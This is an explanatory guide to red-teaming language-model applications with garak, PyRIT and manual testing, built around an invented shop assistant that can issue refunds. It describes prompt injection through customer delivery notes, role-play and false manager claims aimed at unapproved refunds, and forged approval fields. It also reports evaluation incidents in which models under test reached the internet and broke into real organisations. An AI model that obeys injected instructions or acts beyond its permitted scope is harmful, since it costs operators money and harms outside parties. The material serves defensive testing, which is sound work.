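# Red-teaming language-model applications with garak, PyRIT and manual testing

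## What is tested, and with which tools

Red-teaming a language-model application means attacking it, with the owner's permission, to find out how it fails before somebody hostile does. Security engineers took the term from the military. In *garak*, the paper behind one of the tools described below, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) say that red-teaming a language model generally means drawing out undesirable behaviour by interacting with it, usually in a dialogue.

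Companies rarely give customers a language model on its own. The application is the whole deployed system: the model, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), any input and output filters, the documents the system retrieves, the tools the model can call, the permissions for those tools, and the checks that run on the company's servers. The target is whatever receives the test prompts, which may be the model alone or the entire application.

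Companies also test such systems for quality by checking whether the answers are correct and useful when people behave as expected. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* presents red-teaming as a complement to that work, aimed at misuse and high-risk interactions that quality tests may miss.

### A shop assistant that can issue refunds

An online shop, invented for this example, has a support assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads the shop's help pages and customers' orders, and it can call a refund tool, a function on the shop's servers that returns money to the buyer. Refunds above $50 need a person's approval. The shop wants to know whether a customer can get a larger refund without that approval.

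That question is narrower than "is the assistant secure?" and much easier to test. It specifies an attacker (a customer, with a customer's access), an outcome (money leaves the shop) and a rule that the outcome would break. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a failure exists only relative to what a system's operator has decided to allow: "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode." An $80 refund on the assistant's say-so is a breach only because the shop has set a limit. A rude reply or a wrong delivery date is irrelevant to this question.

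### What attackers try

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its training or instructions should make it refuse. Direct prompt injection is text a user types to override the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection puts hostile instructions into material the application processes, such as an email, a file or a web page. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development*, 2026). Data leakage is disclosing information, such as another customer's address, to someone with no right to it. Tool misuse is a tool call that the operator's rules forbid, such as the unapproved refund.

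These overlap, and an attack often combines them. A customer of the shop might use direct injection to cause tool misuse. If the order record includes a customer-written delivery note, the same customer could use indirect injection instead, by putting instructions in the note and waiting for the assistant to read the order.

Injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers can reduce the risk by marking off the untrusted part. Tencent's Zhuque Lab does this in its security scanner, which uses a language model to read files that an attacker may have written. The scanner places the file in a separate block and instructs the model to treat the block as data. The scanner's developers told Help Net Security (*AI-Infra-Guard*, 2026) that this significantly reduces naive to moderate injection, but that it is "a mitigation,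 not a formal guarantee". The shop's developers can likewise mark off their delivery notes, but they would have no guarantee either.

These attacks differ in how much harm they do. In Help Net Security's *Scenario* (2026), Rogerio Chaves, chief technology officer of LangWatch, dismisses jailbreaking as "mostly a PR problem" and says the serious risk is a compromised assistant with access to a database or financial tools. His company makes a testing framework for that risk, so he has a reason to stress it. He is still right for a shop worried about refunds, but a jailbreak could be the main concern for a company whose chatbot talks to children.

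### The bare model and the application

A tester can send prompts directly to the model through its provider's API, without the shop's instructions, documents or tools. The tester can also send them through the shop's own chat window, ideally on a test copy where refunds move no real money. The same attack can succeed in one test and fail in the other.

Suppose first that the bare model, after a little role-play, agrees to grant any refund anybody asks for. Inside the application, that agreement can lead at most to a call to the refund tool. If the server checks its own records for staff approval before it pays, a call for more than $50 without approval fails, no matter what the model wrote. A filter might also have stopped the prompt before it reached the model. The weakness in the model is real, but the customer still gets no money. The model may still promise a refund in writing, which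 could also be a problem for the shop.

Suppose the bare model refuses every published jailbreak in the test set. The application adds customer-written text in orders, a system prompt that may tell the model to accommodate upset buyers, and the refund tool, none of which this test covers. The tool might accept an "approved" field that the model itself fills in, without the server checking it. A customer could then get a refund just by claiming that a manager had agreed. This involves no jailbreak, and the fault lies mostly in the tool's design.

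The tool garak measures how easily a tester can elicit certain behaviours from a language model. Derczynski and colleagues, who developed it, state that it does not deal with problems in the wider system, such as code execution or insufficient access controls, and recommend pairing it with other security tools.

Pointing the tools at the application closes part of the gap, because the prompts then pass through the same instructions and filters as a customer's messages. garak can connect to any web endpoint that returns plain text or JSON, according to NVIDIA's project description, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Microsoft's project page, *PyRIT*, lists connections over HTTP and WebSockets, as well as browser automation, in which a script operates the chat window as a customer would. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), from the comparison site Agent Security Index, puts the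 ability to connect to an application first among the things a buyer should check. However, the tools usually still receive only text, and a reply announcing a refund does not show that the shop paid one.

Testing the model on its own helps with choosing between models or learning which attacks to examine more closely. But only a test of the application can show whether an attack could make the shop lose money.

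### Why the same prompt succeeds once and then fails

A language model can give different replies to identical requests. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next step, so the rest of a reply tends to follow from its opening. If one reply to a refund request opens with "I can" and another opens with "I can't", the first may grant the refund and the second refuse it.

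The model is only one source of the variation. When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it said that repeating an attack on traditional software would likely give similar results. In a generative system, the output can also change because of the application's own logic, the component that selects plugins, or small differences in the wording of the input. The shop's assistant might retrieve one help page on Monday and another on Tuesday because somebody edited the site in between. Derczynski and colleagues point out that providers also update models while they are in use, sometimes from one day to the next.

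One successful attempt therefore shows that a failure is possible under the conditions of that attempt, but one refusal shows very little. A prompt that works one time in ten will look harmless in nine out of ten single tries, and a customer who wants the money can keep trying. This is a practical reason to automate testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own testing, says that one benefit of working at scale is that many attempts can account for randomness and help estimate how likely a particular failure is. garak collects several outputs for each prompt by default.

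### Scans, adaptive attacks and manual testing

For some years people did nearly all of this by hand. The practitioners whom Derczynski and colleagues cite learned largely from online communities, chiefly on Twitter and Discord. Their results depended on individual skill, took a lot of time, and were hard for others to reproduce. A scanner sends a large prepared set of attack prompts, up to thousands in a run, and records the replies in the same form each time, so a team can repeat the test after every change to the application. A single scan could show that the shop's assistant ignores instructions hidden in unusual text encodings but yields to role-play attacks.

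The prepared set of prompts is also the scanner's weakness. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan can make an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what somebody could type. Prompts also become less effective over time, because developers train new models to resist well-known attacks.

Some attacks need a conversation. Models often refuse a direct request but then leak sensitive information over several turns, as Help Net Security reports in describing LangWatch's framework. In that framework, one model plays the attacker. It begins with friendly questions, moves on to hypothetical cases and claims of authority, and applies pressure only near the end. A second model scores each exchange, and the framework adjusts its approach accordingly. The attacking model keeps a memory of every failed attempt, while the framework wipes the target's memory between attempts. PyRIT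 automates the same general kind of attack. When the shop's assistant first refused a large refund, an adaptive attack would use that refusal to choose the next message, while a scanner would record it and send the next prompt on its list.

Manual testing adds an understanding of the shop, which neither approach supplies. A person who has read the refund rules may ask how a manager's approval reaches the server, and may notice that customers can edit a field the assistant later treats as fact. Microsoft has an interest in promoting PyRIT, but it wrote in the tool's announcement that manual probing is often needed to identify blind spots and that automation does not replace it. It also reported that in one exercise on a Copilot product, the team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the outputs in hours instead of weeks. Software assigns the scores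 and sometimes gets them wrong, so testers spend part of the saved time reading the outputs.

garak and PyRIT each support more than one of the three kinds of testing. garak includes some probes that adapt to the replies. PyRIT now includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand. A team that has installed both tools may still have done only one kind of testing.

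### Where garak and PyRIT come from

Leon Derczynski, then a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, developed garak in 2023 and released it that June. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. He and his co-authors modelled it on Nmap, a network scanner from 1997 that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the responses to discover which machines and services are there. Similarly, garak's probes send prompts and its detectors analyse the replies. Its results are less reliable than Nmap's, however, because software can recognise a network service far more reliably than it can decide whether a paragraph of English amounts to a security failure. NVIDIA now backs the project, and according to garak's home page, the company and an outside community both keep it up to date.

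PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, grew out of one-off scripts that Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote in 2022, when it began attacking generative systems. The team already had Counterfit, an automation framework that Microsoft had released in 2021 for older kinds of machine learning, but found that it did not suit generative systems. The team added features to the scripts as it needed them for each new system, and published the result as open-source software on 22 February 2024. PyRIT was built around a loop that sends a prompt, scores the reply, and uses the score to produce the next prompt. The AI Red Team still develops it with outside contributors.

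In May 2026 Microsoft added RAMPART, a testing framework built on PyRIT. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the AI Red Team, told The Hacker News that PyRIT is for security researchers who probe a finished system from outside, while RAMPART is for engineers who write tests as they build one.

Other tools have some of the same functions. Promptfoo, an open-source command-line tool and library for evaluating and red-teaming applications, reads test cases from configuration files. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo, which now describes itself as part of OpenAI and still under an open-source licence. Giskard is an open-source Python library for testing systems that act through tools, and it includes a vulnerability scanner.

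The company behind Giskard has also tested PyRIT on an AI agent that handles payments, a case close to the shop's. Giskard's *Agentic AI risks* reports that PyRIT ran 520 tests with 25 attack techniques and found none of the agent's 39 vulnerabilities. Giskard acknowledges that it sells a competing product. It also ran PyRIT without a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. In Microsoft's description of PyRIT, a security professional chooses the strategy and supplies the first prompts, so the result is weak evidence of what PyRIT can do when used competently. It better shows what happens when someone runs an attack tool without a specific question to answer, which is why somebody at the shop has to tell the tool about the $50 limit.

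## The order of a test campaign

A test campaign is one planned round of attacks on an application, from deciding what to look for to checking that a repair worked. Teams run campaigns in different ways. *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, a paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a typical process of four steps but no single formula. This section uses nine smaller stages because a team can lose track of a real weakness or keep a false finding whenever the work moves to a different tool or person.

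Software gives each reply a verdict of success or failure. A hit is an output or conversation whose verdict is a successful attack, and it becomes a confirmed hit when a person reads the text and agrees. An effect is a disclosure or change of state that appears in the application's own records. A finding is a reproducible failure, documented with its effect and conditions. In the table, a case is one suspected way of causing one harm.

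| Stage | Output | A case moves forward when |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | Harmful outcomes, each with an attacker, that attacker's access and the rule at stake | The application could plausibly cause the outcome, and its owner permits the test |
| Test environment | A copy of the application, with test accounts, keys and logs | A harmless request appears in the logs, and a request to an outside system fails |
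| Manual exploration | Notes on how the application behaves and which inputs the attacker controls | One of those inputs could influence the outcome in scope |
| Broad scan | Every reply, with its verdict | A detector marks the reply as a hit, or a tester picks it for a spot check |
| Triage | Confirmed hits, grouped by technique | A reader upholds the hit, and the technique could serve the outcome in scope |
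| Adaptive attacks | Whole conversations, with their verdicts | A reader upholds the verdict, or the attack came close, for instance by triggering a tool call that the server refused |
| Manual exploitation | The shortest sequence of steps that works, with the account and settings it needs | The steps work again in fresh sessions, even if only some of the time |
| Check against application records | The trace (the application's record of the request), matched to the conversation | The records show the disclosure or change of state |
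| Retest after the fix | Results for the original attack and its variants | The effect no longer occurs and normal requests still work, which closes the case; otherwise it returns to the developers |

Attempts that need little of a tester's time come first, because software can send thousands of prompts overnight, while a person can spend all day on one promising route. If a tester discovers a trick by hand late in the campaign, it can go back into the scan as a new prompt. Attacks that the server checks currently block should stay in the notes, since the underlying weakness may matter once the shop gives its assistant another tool.

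### Starting from the harm

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's AI Red Team recommends that testers start with the harm an application could do and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The same model may help one customer write fiction and another summarise patients' records, and a list of jailbreaks doesn't account for the different harms in each case. The team describes each case by its system, actor, techniques, underlying weakness and impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident.

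The shop works backwards from money leaving its account. To cause that, an attacker must either fake the staff approval or stay under the $50 limit. An attacker could stay under the limit by requesting two $40 refunds on one $80 order, an attack that a published set of jailbreaks is unlikely to contain. The shop has to decide, preferably before testing starts, whether splitting a refund this way breaks its rule.

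The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) devotes two of its 15 steps to this work. In the first, testers meet with developers and people who know the business to write risk scenarios, which state what could go wrong and what damage it would do. In the second, the testers turn these into attack scenarios, which specify where the attacker gets in and which techniques the attacker combines. The institute also wants teams to decide in advance whether they intend to confirm that an attack might work, that it probably would, or that it does. The shop wants to know whether the attack does work, so its test copy must be able to carry out a refund.

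Microsoft's team built PyRIT because the number and variety of products had made purely manual testing impractical. The team says the tool helped it find serious weaknesses faster and cover more kinds of risk, but warns against using such tools to remove people from the process. People decide which risks deserve attention and design attacks that run across several components. Some replies also need a reader who has medical training, for example, or who knows the user's language and culture. This evidence comes from one company testing its own products with its own tool. Microsoft did not compare campaigns that start from harms with campaigns that start from attacks, so the advice rests on practitioners' judgement.

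### Permission, accounts and money

Before anyone sends an attack prompt, the application's owner should agree in writing to the systems, methods and dates. The shop cannot give all of this permission itself, because it rents its model from a provider and another company handles its payments. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells teams to check suppliers' terms, stay within their query limits, and avoid overloading services shared with other customers. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) also asks for deconfliction, which means making sure that the system's defenders can tell the test from a real attack.

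Testing will set off alarms, so the Japanese institute suggests arranging beforehand to suppress alerts. The shop should leave its input and output filters on, though, because without them testers would be attacking an application that no customer uses. An extra test with the filters off can be useful, for example to learn what happens once somebody gets past a filter, but its results should be labeled separately.

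A test on the live application can slow the service for customers, and it can degrade an application that learns from what users type. A staging copy, which real customers never use, avoids both problems, but its results may differ from the live system's. Giving the copy the same model version, system prompt, filters and permissions can reduce the difference. The shop should replace the copy's payment connection with one that moves no real money.

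Testers need at least two customer accounts to check, without involving a real person, whether one customer's details leak to another. Both accounts should have a customer's ordinary rights, because an $80 refund obtained through an administrator's account doesn't show whether the customer in the threat model could get one. A separate staff account lets testers see what a genuine approval looks like in the records. When the attacks end, the shop deletes the accounts and restores any settings it changed.

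Adaptive attacks can get expensive, because a single turn may involve paid calls to an attacking model, the target and a judge (a language model that decides whether the attack worked). The team should set a hard spending cap with the provider before leaving a tool running overnight. OWASP lists "denial of wallet" (running up the victim's bill) among the attacks to consider, so the team needs to know whether that is in scope.

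The Japanese institute asks teams to agree on criteria for stopping the exercise. The shop might stop if a real customer's data appears in a reply or a refund reaches a real bank account. Testers should report an urgent weakness immediately, without waiting for the final report.

### Keeping tests away from other people's systems

A test environment also needs a barrier between it and the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs in which models attacked simulated computer systems. In each incident, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's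 review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed either.

Meta disclosed a similar case, which The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* also attributes to an error in Irregular's test settings. Google was the last to tell the public, in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers the breaches at these three companies and OpenAI a single issue and told all four in late July.

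These models were instructed to attack, and in Anthropic's tests they ran without the safeguards on its public models. A shop's refund assistant is far less likely to break into anything, but the shop could make the same mistake of relying on a prompt where it needs a network rule. Anthropic says that checking every internet route beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also thinks that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

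The shop's testers can block all outgoing traffic from the test machines except the connections they need, such as those to the model provider and the test copy. They can check the block by trying, from those machines, to open an unrelated web page and send an email to an outside address. Both attempts should fail. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Testers can avoid this by using addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

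### One suspected refund, from first chat to retest

Suppose a tester logs in as a customer and asks about an order. The assistant repeats the customer's delivery note, so text written by customers evidently reaches the model. The tester also notes how the assistant refuses requests. If it refuses by changing the subject, a detector that looks for stock refusal phrases will misclassify the response, and the team should know this before scanning.

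Suppose the scan then produces several hits from role-play. In triage, a reader discards the reply in which the assistant wrote a pirate story and keeps the one in which it accepted a customer's claim to be a manager. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated scans wrongly report many attacks as successful, and it recommends treating their results as candidates for experts to check. OWASP also warns that the software misses some successful attacks, so the table lets testers pick out some replies that no detector has marked.

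An adaptive attack can now open with the claim of authority and aim for the actual objective, a refund above $50 without staff approval. PyRIT's scorer checks whether each conversation reached that objective. A tester reads the successes and near misses, removes the turns that make no difference, and tries the same idea through the delivery note. The Japanese institute recommends designing such attacks by working backwards from the output that would do damage in the next component. Here that output is a refund call with the approval field filled in.

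The team checks the payment records to see whether this led to a refund. It can document the effect if the records show $80 paid without staff approval, but it does not pursue the case as a refund finding if they show no payment.

Suppose the developers then make the server look up approvals itself. The tester repeats the original steps, then tries variants such as a request in the delivery note or two refunds of $40. Repeating the steps requires a complete log of them. A patch that only blocks the word "manager" would stop the original attack but miss the variants. The tester also checks that a properly approved refund still goes through. Microsoft's *Lessons* recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks.

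### Whether to explore or scan first

In that example a person explored the application before the scan, but the Japan AI Safety Institute starts its attacks with the scan. Once the scenarios are ready, its testers run a broad set of known attacks that are not specific to the application. Experts then check the possible vulnerabilities by trial and error, build tailored attacks from those they confirm, and attack the whole system. The institute considers it efficient to base manual work on automated results. Testers do not have to discover by hand that a well-known jailbreak works on an assistant, and the team gets, with little effort, a baseline to compare with later versions.

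The reason to explore first is to learn what is worth automating. A tester who has seen the assistant repeat a delivery note can configure the tools to put prompts in delivery notes. A scan that only uses the chat window could report no problems without testing that route. Giskard's unsuccessful run of PyRIT without a threat model is weak evidence for exploring first.

Either order can also narrow what testers look for. Those who read the scan results first may spend their time on variations of published jailbreaks, while those who explore first may build the whole scan around their first idea. Neither Microsoft nor the Japanese institute reports a trial comparing the two orders.

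Both sides define the harm before they attack and want people to check the software's results, so they disagree less than it seems. If the team has never tested the application, a few hours of exploration before scanning are probably worthwhile. They can at least prevent an overnight scan from collecting thousands of copies of the same login error. A team that already knows the application, or only wants to compare two models, can reasonably scan first.

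### How OWASP divides the work

OWASP divides testing by the part of the system under examination:

- The model phase covers the model in isolation, including its resistance to attack, its biases and the security of its development.
- The implementation phase covers the guardrails around the model and the documents it retrieves.
- The system phase covers the other components, the infrastructure and the supply chain.
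- The runtime phase covers what happens when people and other AI components act on the output.

The implementation phase covers the shop's system prompt and delivery notes, and the system phase covers its refund server. The runtime phase includes a weakness the shop might easily overlook. If the employee who approves large refunds reads only the assistant's summary of the case, an attacker who can influence the summary may get the employee's approval.

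OWASP numbers the phases but does not expect teams to run them all at once or even in sequence. Their timing depends on where the model is in its life cycle, from acquisition to daily use. OWASP gives the working order in a separate list of 11 activities, from scoping to retesting and a report on the retest. The table at the start of this section splits one of these activities, "Execution of testing", into exploration, scan, triage and the later attacks. The table omits another activity on OWASP's list, a review of how the testing itself went.

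OWASP recommends reusing attack patterns between phases to check whether those that worked on the model also work in the complete system. It adds that some tests do not need the model. For example, a tester can check a content filter with offending text written by hand, which may be quicker than getting a model to produce it. The shop rents its model and cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot carry out much of the model phase and would do better to start with implementation.

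The 2025 guide has no second edition so far. In mid-2026 the project's page, OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation*, still listed it, along with newer documents on choosing vendors and tools. For testing agents, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* refers readers to a separate guide produced with the Cloud Security Alliance.

### When the order changes

If an application can act through tools, the team should examine the tools before it works on prompts. It needs to know what each tool can do, whose permissions the tool uses, and what the server checks. For example, a tester can call the refund tool in the test copy directly with a forged approval. If the server pays, the shop has a serious fault, which it can repair without waiting for a scan to find the prompts that trigger it. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, presented at the 2024 Black Hat security conference, that largely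 exploited weak search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model.

With such an agent, testers should also check the records after every attempt. A successful refund changes the order record that the next attempt depends on, so they have to restore the test data each time. The OWASP AI Exchange lists persistent memory poisoning as a threat to agents, in which hostile text stays in an agent's memory and affects later work. Testers should therefore clear the memory between attempts too, unless they are testing for that threat.

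Some applications have a chat window but no API, the programming interface a tool would use to send prompts. Testers then have to start by exploring the application manually, which may take up most of the campaign. Once they know which steps are worth repeating, they can automate them in a browser, but this is usually slower than using an API, and a change to the page can break it. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends running manual tests through a proxy, a relay that keeps a copy of every prompt. Without an API, these copies may be the testers' only complete record of what they sent.

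After a small model update, a campaign can begin with the retest. Testers repeat the attacks behind earlier findings, rerun the earlier scan and compare the results. Microsoft similarly uses PyRIT to compare versions of a product and its system prompt. OWASP considers fixed prompt sets useful for tracking changes in a model, but warns that results also vary by chance. If the comparison shows no real change, the team can reasonably stop there, though it has tested only attacks it already knew.

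A team that releases software every week cannot go through all nine stages each time. It can scan every release, repeat its old attacks, and run a full campaign at intervals. The Japanese institute recommends further red-teaming after launch, periodically or as needed. A new tool, a new source of documents or a higher refund limit changes what an attacker could gain, so the team should run the next full campaign sooner after any of these changes, even if the latest scan found no problems.

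## How a garak scan produces its scores

A garak scan reduces thousands of replies to a few percentages and grades, all of which depend on the scan's settings and the version of garak. *Garak Evaluar*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 0.17.0 to September 2026. garak's command-line reference shows a development build of 0.17.2 from 16 October, so 0.17.1 had probably come out by then.

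None of the probe families in NVIDIA's project description deals with refunds, so the shop's testers write their own probe, which they can add to garak as a plugin. Each of its 40 prompts asks the assistant for an $80 refund without staff approval and uses a different role-play or claim of authority.

### One prompt from start to finish

The harness, which runs the scan, loads the probe and looks up which detectors go with it. If the tester asks for a buff, the harness then passes the prompts through it to reword or encode them. By default, garak sends only the altered prompts, so the scan cannot show whether the alteration made a difference. A separate setting includes the originals too.

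Next, the generator, garak's name for the connector to the target, sends the prompt and collects the replies. The default number of outputs per prompt is five in garak's configuration guide but ten in NVIDIA's project description, so readers of an unfamiliar report should check the number. For the shop's test copy, the testers can use the connector for web endpoints. They enter the address and the access key, mark where the prompt goes in the request, and name the response field that contains the reply. Every request should open a new session so that earlier attempts do not affect later ones.

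Some models repeat the prompt before they answer. garak removes the repeated text, because a detector that searches for certain words might otherwise find them in the attacker's prompt.

The detector gives each output a score from 0 to 1. According to garak's *FAQ*, most detectors either look for keywords or use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The shop's detector is a classifier that recognises replies granting the refund. The evaluator then counts the output as a hit if its score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. Suppose the assistant writes that it will see what it can do about the $80, and the detector gives this reply a score of 0.45. The reply passes, but with a threshold of 0.4 it would be a hit. Changing the threshold between two scans can therefore change the results even when the replies are identical.

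A probe can have several detectors, though garak normally runs only the main one to save time. Each detector checks the same outputs separately, so one can miss what another catches. In garak's *Reading the results*, which walks through a 2023 scan of the small model GPT-2, one list of profanities matched none of the 20 outputs and another matched three.

garak records all this in a report file, with one entry per line. The file contains the scan's settings, every prompt and reply, and the scores. garak's *Reporting* lists three status codes for a prompt: 0 if garak has not sent it, 1 if the target has replied, and 2 if garak has also evaluated the replies. garak writes one entry when the replies arrive and another after evaluation, so counting lines does not give the number of prompts. Once a detector has finished with a probe, garak adds an entry with the totals. It also produces an HTML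 summary and a separate hit log, which contains only the hits.

Triage naturally starts with the hit log, but the spot checks of unmarked replies require the full report. These checks can also catch error messages that garak has recorded as passes. garak leaves outputs it cannot score out of the totals, but it scores an error message like any other reply. If the testers' login expires halfway through the scan, the assistant may answer every remaining prompt with a request to log in. The detector finds no refund in those replies, so garak records each one as a pass, making the assistant look more secure than it is.

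### Fixed and adaptive probes

The shop's probe uses a fixed set of 40 prompts that the testers wrote in advance, and the assistant's answer to one doesn't affect the next. Some other probes build their prompts from templates at the start of a scan, but the replies don't affect those prompts either.

garak's atkgen probe is adaptive: a second language model attacks the target, reacts to what it writes and tries to draw out toxic language. NVIDIA describes atkgen as a prototype. The attacking model is a version of GPT-2 trained further on attempts that had previously produced toxic replies, and toxicity is the only goal it supports. It would be no use for obtaining a refund.

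The agent breaker probe, which attacks the tools a target makes available, is closer to the shop's problem. Rubinlake reports that garak added it in version 0.15.0, in May 2026, and that it is garak's only probe for testing agents.

Adaptive probes are usually slower, because each message has to wait for the previous reply. Their results are also harder to compare, since a second scan may send different prompts. If the assistant does better the second time, the developers may have fixed it, or the attacking model may have happened to write weaker prompts.

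### Choosing tests by the behaviour that matters

Derczynski and colleagues argue that what counts as a failure depends on what the operator allows. This is a problem for any general scanner, because a particular company may not share its developers' ideas of bad behaviour. Garak addresses this with context-aware scanning, which lets testers choose attacks according to which behaviour would be unacceptable in their own deployment.

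*Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* in garak distinguishes the technique of an attack from its intent. The technique is how the attack reaches the model, such as asking it to play somebody's grandmother. The intent is the behaviour the attacker wants, such as giving away software product keys. An ordinary probe has a fixed intent, chosen by its author. A newer type, the IntentProbe, combines one technique with whichever intents the tester selects. A software company could use the grandmother technique to test for leaked product keys, and a company with a chatbot for children could use it to test for hate speech.

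Testers select intents from a catalogue with four branches: Chat, Tasks, Meta and Safety. They can choose a single behaviour or a category, and if they choose nothing, garak tests the whole Safety branch. Garak builds the prompts from a short instruction attached to each behaviour, then runs the detectors assigned to that behaviour. The report has a grid with a result for every combination of technique and intent. The totals count evaluations, so 200 outputs appear as 400 if two detectors evaluate each one.

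Unlike an ordinary scan, context-aware scanning also compares the target's behavior under attack with its behavior when nobody attacks it, which garak's developers call its policy. If the shop's assistant grants $80 refunds to customers who simply ask, the role-play in the testers' prompts makes little difference, and training the assistant to resist role-play would not solve the problem. The testers can check for this without the new feature by sending a plain request 200 times and counting the hits.

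The documentation describes context-aware scanning as "experimental and incomplete as of July 2026", and some behaviours have no test yet. The catalogue draws mainly on behaviours that researchers have already discussed, so it is unlikely to include one shop's $50 limit. The testers would have to add that intent and a detector for it themselves, which would be almost as much work as writing their own probe. For now, the feature is more useful for choosing among general risks, such as hate speech or illegal instructions.

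### Pass rate, attack success rate and interval

The shop's scan sends 40 prompts and collects five outputs for each, 200 in all. The detector marks 24 as hits, so the ASR is 24 divided by 200, or 12%, and the pass rate is 88%. garak also prints "FAIL" next to the result if even one output is a hit, so an assistant that grants one refund in 200 attempts gets the same label as one that grants 150.

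If a detector has scored at least 30 outputs, garak adds a confidence interval, which indicates how far the ASR might be off because of chance. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means it draws 200 verdicts at random from the original 200 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the ASR of this new set and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For the shop, it runs from roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. This method assumes that the 200 outputs are independent, but replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. A probe with five prompts and five outputs per prompt gets no interval because it produces only 25 outputs.

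The interval can also allow for the detector's mistakes, but only if someone has measured the detector's sensitivity (the share of real successes it flags) and specificity (the share of real failures it leaves unflagged). Otherwise garak calculates the interval as if the detector were perfect. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* says that the developers have not evaluated every detector against labelled examples, and nobody has measured the one the shop's testers have just written. Suppose a person reads the 24 hits and finds that 12 are refusals that mention the $80. If the detector missed no real successes, the real success rate is 6%, which lies outside the interval.

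### Allowing for repeated attempts

An ASR of 12% may sound tolerable, but a customer who fails can try again. garak's developers give this as their reason for reporting a second figure, hit@k: the average chance, over prompts, that at least one of k attempts with a prompt is a hit. They took the method from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. For a prompt with n attempts and c hits, the formula is:

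hit@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain no hit. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random all fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. If a prompt has five attempts and one hit, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no hit, so hit@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Choosing all five attempts always includes the hit, so hit@5 is 100%. garak calculates hit@k for each prompt and then averages the results.

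The result depends on how the 24 hits are spread over the 40 prompts:

| Prompts with hits | Hits on each | ASR | hit@2 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Five on four prompts, four on the other | 12% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | Three on six prompts, two on the other three | 12% | 18.75% | 22.5% |
| 24 | One on each | 12% | 24% | 60% |

If the hits fall on five prompts, a few tricks work almost every time and the rest never do. Trying again barely helps a customer who has picked the wrong trick, and the developers can look for what those five prompts have in common. If the hits fall on 24 prompts, most of the tricks work occasionally, and a customer who keeps trying has a good chance with almost any of them. Blocking individual phrases would then achieve little, and the shop would do better to make the server check for approval.

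The 60% is an average over the testers' own 40 prompts. It does not estimate the share of dishonest customers who would get a refund, because real customers would choose their prompts differently. Each prompt had exactly five attempts, so hit@5 records only whether any of them produced a hit, and a second scan could easily give a different figure. The formula cannot estimate the chance of success in 20 attempts from a scan with only five per prompt.

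False hits raise hit@k more than the ASR. If an assistant never grants an improper refund, but the detector wrongly flags 2% of its replies at random, the ASR will be about 2% and hit@5 will be almost 10%, because each prompt has five replies that could be wrongly flagged. Testers should read the hits before worrying about a high hit@5, particularly if most prompts with hits have only one.

By default, garak reports hit@k for one attempt and for the full number of attempts. Testers can ask for values in between. For each k, garak leaves out any prompt with fewer than k outputs that it could score, and states how many prompts remain. The report's summary data lists hit@k, the rate of successful attacks, beside the main score, which is a pass rate, so a higher number is better for the main score but worse for hit@k.

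### Comparing the target with other models

A pass rate of 88% might be excellent on a difficult probe but poor on an easy one. garak's developers therefore run the built-in probes on a set of reference models and calculate the average pass rate and the standard deviation, which measures how much the models' pass rates vary. The Z-score is the target's pass rate minus that average, divided by the standard deviation, so a positive score means the target did better than the reference average.

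The shop's own probe has no Z-score, because nobody has run the reference models on it. Suppose the assistant also passes 88% of the time on one of garak's built-in probes. The same replies would give it a Z-score of +1.5 if the reference models averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, but −2 if they averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

A target can also get a good Z-score while failing most of the time. If the reference models average only 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target that passes 35% of the time also scores +1.5, even though almost two-thirds of the attacks succeeded. The Z-score could help a company choose between models, but it doesn't show that a model is safe to connect to a shop's refund tool.

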